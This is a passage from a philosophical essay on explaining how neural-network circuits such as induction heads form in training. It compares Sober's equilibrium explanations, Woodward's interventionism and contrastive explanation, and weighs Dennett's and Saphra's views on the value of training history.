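Almost all starting weights lead to the same strength of copying. The exceptions are those where v is exactly −u, which shrink to zero. Sober's explanations allow for such exceptions. In *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, Pendergraft discusses Sober's example of a population in which selection favours whichever of two traits is rarer. Any mixture of the traits reaches a stable balance, but selection can't restore a trait that has disappeared. In a real network, random starting weights would almost never satisfy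 v = −u exactly, and if they did, noise in training would soon break the equality.

To give an equilibrium explanation of a real circuit, a researcher would have to show that it forms across many random seeds and many orderings of the training text. Training must also have run long enough to settle. Otherwise, two outcomes might be earlier and later stages of the same process. Saphra's team worried about this with their clusters of text classifiers.

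Some outcomes will fail this test. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that little things early in training can send a model in a direction it can't recover from. Sober calls an equilibrium "local" if only some starting points lead to it, and the explanation then has to specify which ones.

Philosophers disagree about whether equilibrium explanations are causal. Michael Strevens thinks they are. He argues that explaining why a ball rolls to the bottom of a basin includes some information about the ball's actual history, namely that it started somewhere on the rim. Rice replies that this minimal information isn't what makes the explanation good. Such models also often misdescribe the causes, for example by assuming an infinite population, much as the table assumes very small steps. Pendergraft agrees with those who require explanations to be causal, but denies that adding causal information always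 improves an explanation.

Rice and Pendergraft therefore agree on the point that matters for the redundancy argument. No explanation of a training run could contain more detail about the weights than the full record of updates. But the equilibrium explanation shows that the circuit would have formed from different starting weights too, which the record doesn't show.

### Changing the cause

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account instead looks for what would have made a difference. According to Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, Intervention*, a good explanation can answer questions about how the outcome would have changed if conditions had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate this with a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

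height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error.

A rule relating a plant's height to the water it receives can be far from a law of nature and still help to explain the height, if it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would be with a certain amount of extra water. A record of every cell division in the plant would not by itself contain that information.

For the simplified induction circuit, the corresponding formula is

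a = ln(f/(1 − f)) − ln(q/(1 − q)),

where f is how often the copied token is right and q is the probability it would have without copying. With q at 10 percent, raising f from 30 to 50 percent increases the strength of copying from 1.35 to 2.20, and lowering f to 10 percent reduces it to zero.

On this account, a loss-reduction claim has to identify a feature of training that would change the circuit if it were changed. "It reduced loss" is too vague, because under idealised training that is true of every collection of weights, but "it reduced loss on repeated text" can be tested. Wang and Murfet came close to the ideal test when they varied how much errors on repeated tokens counted, and the induction heads grew or failed to form accordingly. Fodor's problem remains, however, when two descriptions of the text always apply together, because no such change can show which one matters.

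Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, points out that Woodward's account is also limited, because basic interventionism easily allows high-level explanations but doesn't show that they are ever better than detailed ones. Someone who knew exactly how each weight responds to each piece of text could also work out what would happen if f changed. So interventionism shows that the reason explains something, contrary to the redundancy argument, but not that it is the best explanation. Rice, following Sober, thinks the choice between generality and detail depends largely on what one wants to know.

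Sober's and Woodward's accounts are compatible, although Sober emphasises what makes no difference and Woodward emphasises what does. In the simplified circuit, the starting weights almost never affect the final strength of copying, while f does. A researcher who established both facts about a real circuit would have a good explanation by either standard.

### Rather than what?

Whether an explanation is good also depends on what we compare the outcome with. Pendergraft recounts an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which a candle falls on a curtain and the house burns down. Suppose the candle had fallen on the curtain before without harm because the curtain was treated with fire retardant, but a recent cleaning had worn the retardant away. The owner wants to know why the house burned this time when it hadn't before, and so may learn more from the fact about the cleaning than from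 a detailed history of the candle's fall.

Likewise, someone who asks why a network has an induction circuit could have at least three comparisons in mind:

| Comparison | What explains it in the simplified circuit |
|---|---|
| This circuit rather than none | The copied token is right more often than the network would otherwise predict |
| This circuit rather than another | The starting values of u and v |
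| Now rather than later | The starting values, and how often the copied token is right |

"Because it reduces loss on repeated text" is a good explanation of why a network has a copying circuit, but not of why it has a particular one. The circuit that ends with weights of 0.64 and 2.10 copies exactly as strongly as the one that ends with 1.16 and 1.16. Both reduce the loss by the same amount, so the reduction can't explain why a network has one and not the other. Similarly, fit to the training data can't explain why a bracket network learned to count brackets or to check their nesting, because both methods fitted the data equally well.

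When the circuit forms depends on both the text and the starting weights. While u and v are small and equal, they grow at a rate of f − q, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. At a rate of 0.2, growing tenfold takes ln 10/0.2 = 11.5 units. A circuit that starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1 therefore forms 11.5 units later, but it ends up just as strong. If the copied token is right 50 percent of the time, the rate is 0.4 and the delay falls to 5.8 units.

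When Chen, Luo and Pan ignored the most influential text, the induction heads still formed, but later. That text partly explains why the heads formed when they did, but not why the network had them at all.

### Dennett and Saphra on history

Dennett and Saphra seem to give opposite advice about whether to study a system's history. Dennett holds that we can confirm what a design is good for without knowing how it came about, and that the history can't settle that question. Saphra writes in The Gradient that if we ignore how a system develops, it is hard to distinguish "a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

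Much of the conflict disappears if we separate what a circuit is good for now from why it arose in training. Researchers can often answer the first question by testing the finished network, but those tests don't show why the circuit arose. Dennett's claim is plausible for the first question and Saphra's for the second. Dennett still says we should hope that science uncovers the history, though not because it will answer all our questions about purpose. Saphra accepts that some simple claims need no history.

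But separating the two questions doesn't fully defend Dennett's view. A free-floating rationale, such as the one for the plover's display, is supposed to answer both, so history can't be completely neutral.

Equilibrium explanation is the best defence of Dennett's position. He says that the theory of natural selection can prove how history could have gone, but not exactly how it went. If nearly every possible history would have produced a trait because of the same benefit, we can explain the trait without knowing which history occurred.

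This defence works only if we can tell that nearly every history would have had that result. An induction head looks the same whether 99 percent of random seeds would have produced one or only 1 percent. To find out, researchers need other training runs, although they may not need a detailed record of this one. Saphra also recommends such comparisons. She told Quanta that if a structure and a behaviour occur together across many random seeds, with everything else controlled, researchers can make a much stronger claim than they could by studying a single finished model.

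Dennett may already accept part of this. In his 1993 reply, he agreed with Bennett that hypotheses about evolution or learning can justify our confidence that a purpose will extend to new cases. So he seems to think it matters that some process of selection or learning occurred, even if the details of that process don't matter.

They still disagree about whether development is good evidence of what a structure does now. Saphra's example is the finding that a language model represents words similarly when they are closely linked in a sentence's grammar. This could mean that the model builds sentences out of grammatical units. But in "My uncle drove me to a football match", the model might link "football" and "match" merely because the words often occur together. Saphra thinks the training history makes the grammatical explanation more credible, because models first learn relations between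 nearby words and learn longer-range relations more easily when they can build them on short, familiar phrases.

Dennett's advice to ignore the record of development would exclude this evidence. Researchers could still test the finished model on words that are grammatically linked but rarely occur together. But Saphra has a good reason to want more than tests of the finished model, because interventions such as ablation can mislead. She also expects that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two will arise together, and only checkpoints can show whether they did.

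Both also appeal to prediction. Dennett judges a claim about function by whether it will remain useful for interpreting the thing. Saphra says we need to know why a model works as it does to predict its future behaviour. Whether history helps with prediction is therefore partly an empirical question.

Saphra cites a fine-tuning study by Lovering and colleagues. They learned more about the model's eventual performance by analysing the fine-tuning data and measuring how easily they could extract a feature at the start than by examining the model at the end. This supports her view for models that developers will keep training. Dennett's advice is safer for a network whose weights will never change again, provided researchers can test it on the kinds of input it will receive.
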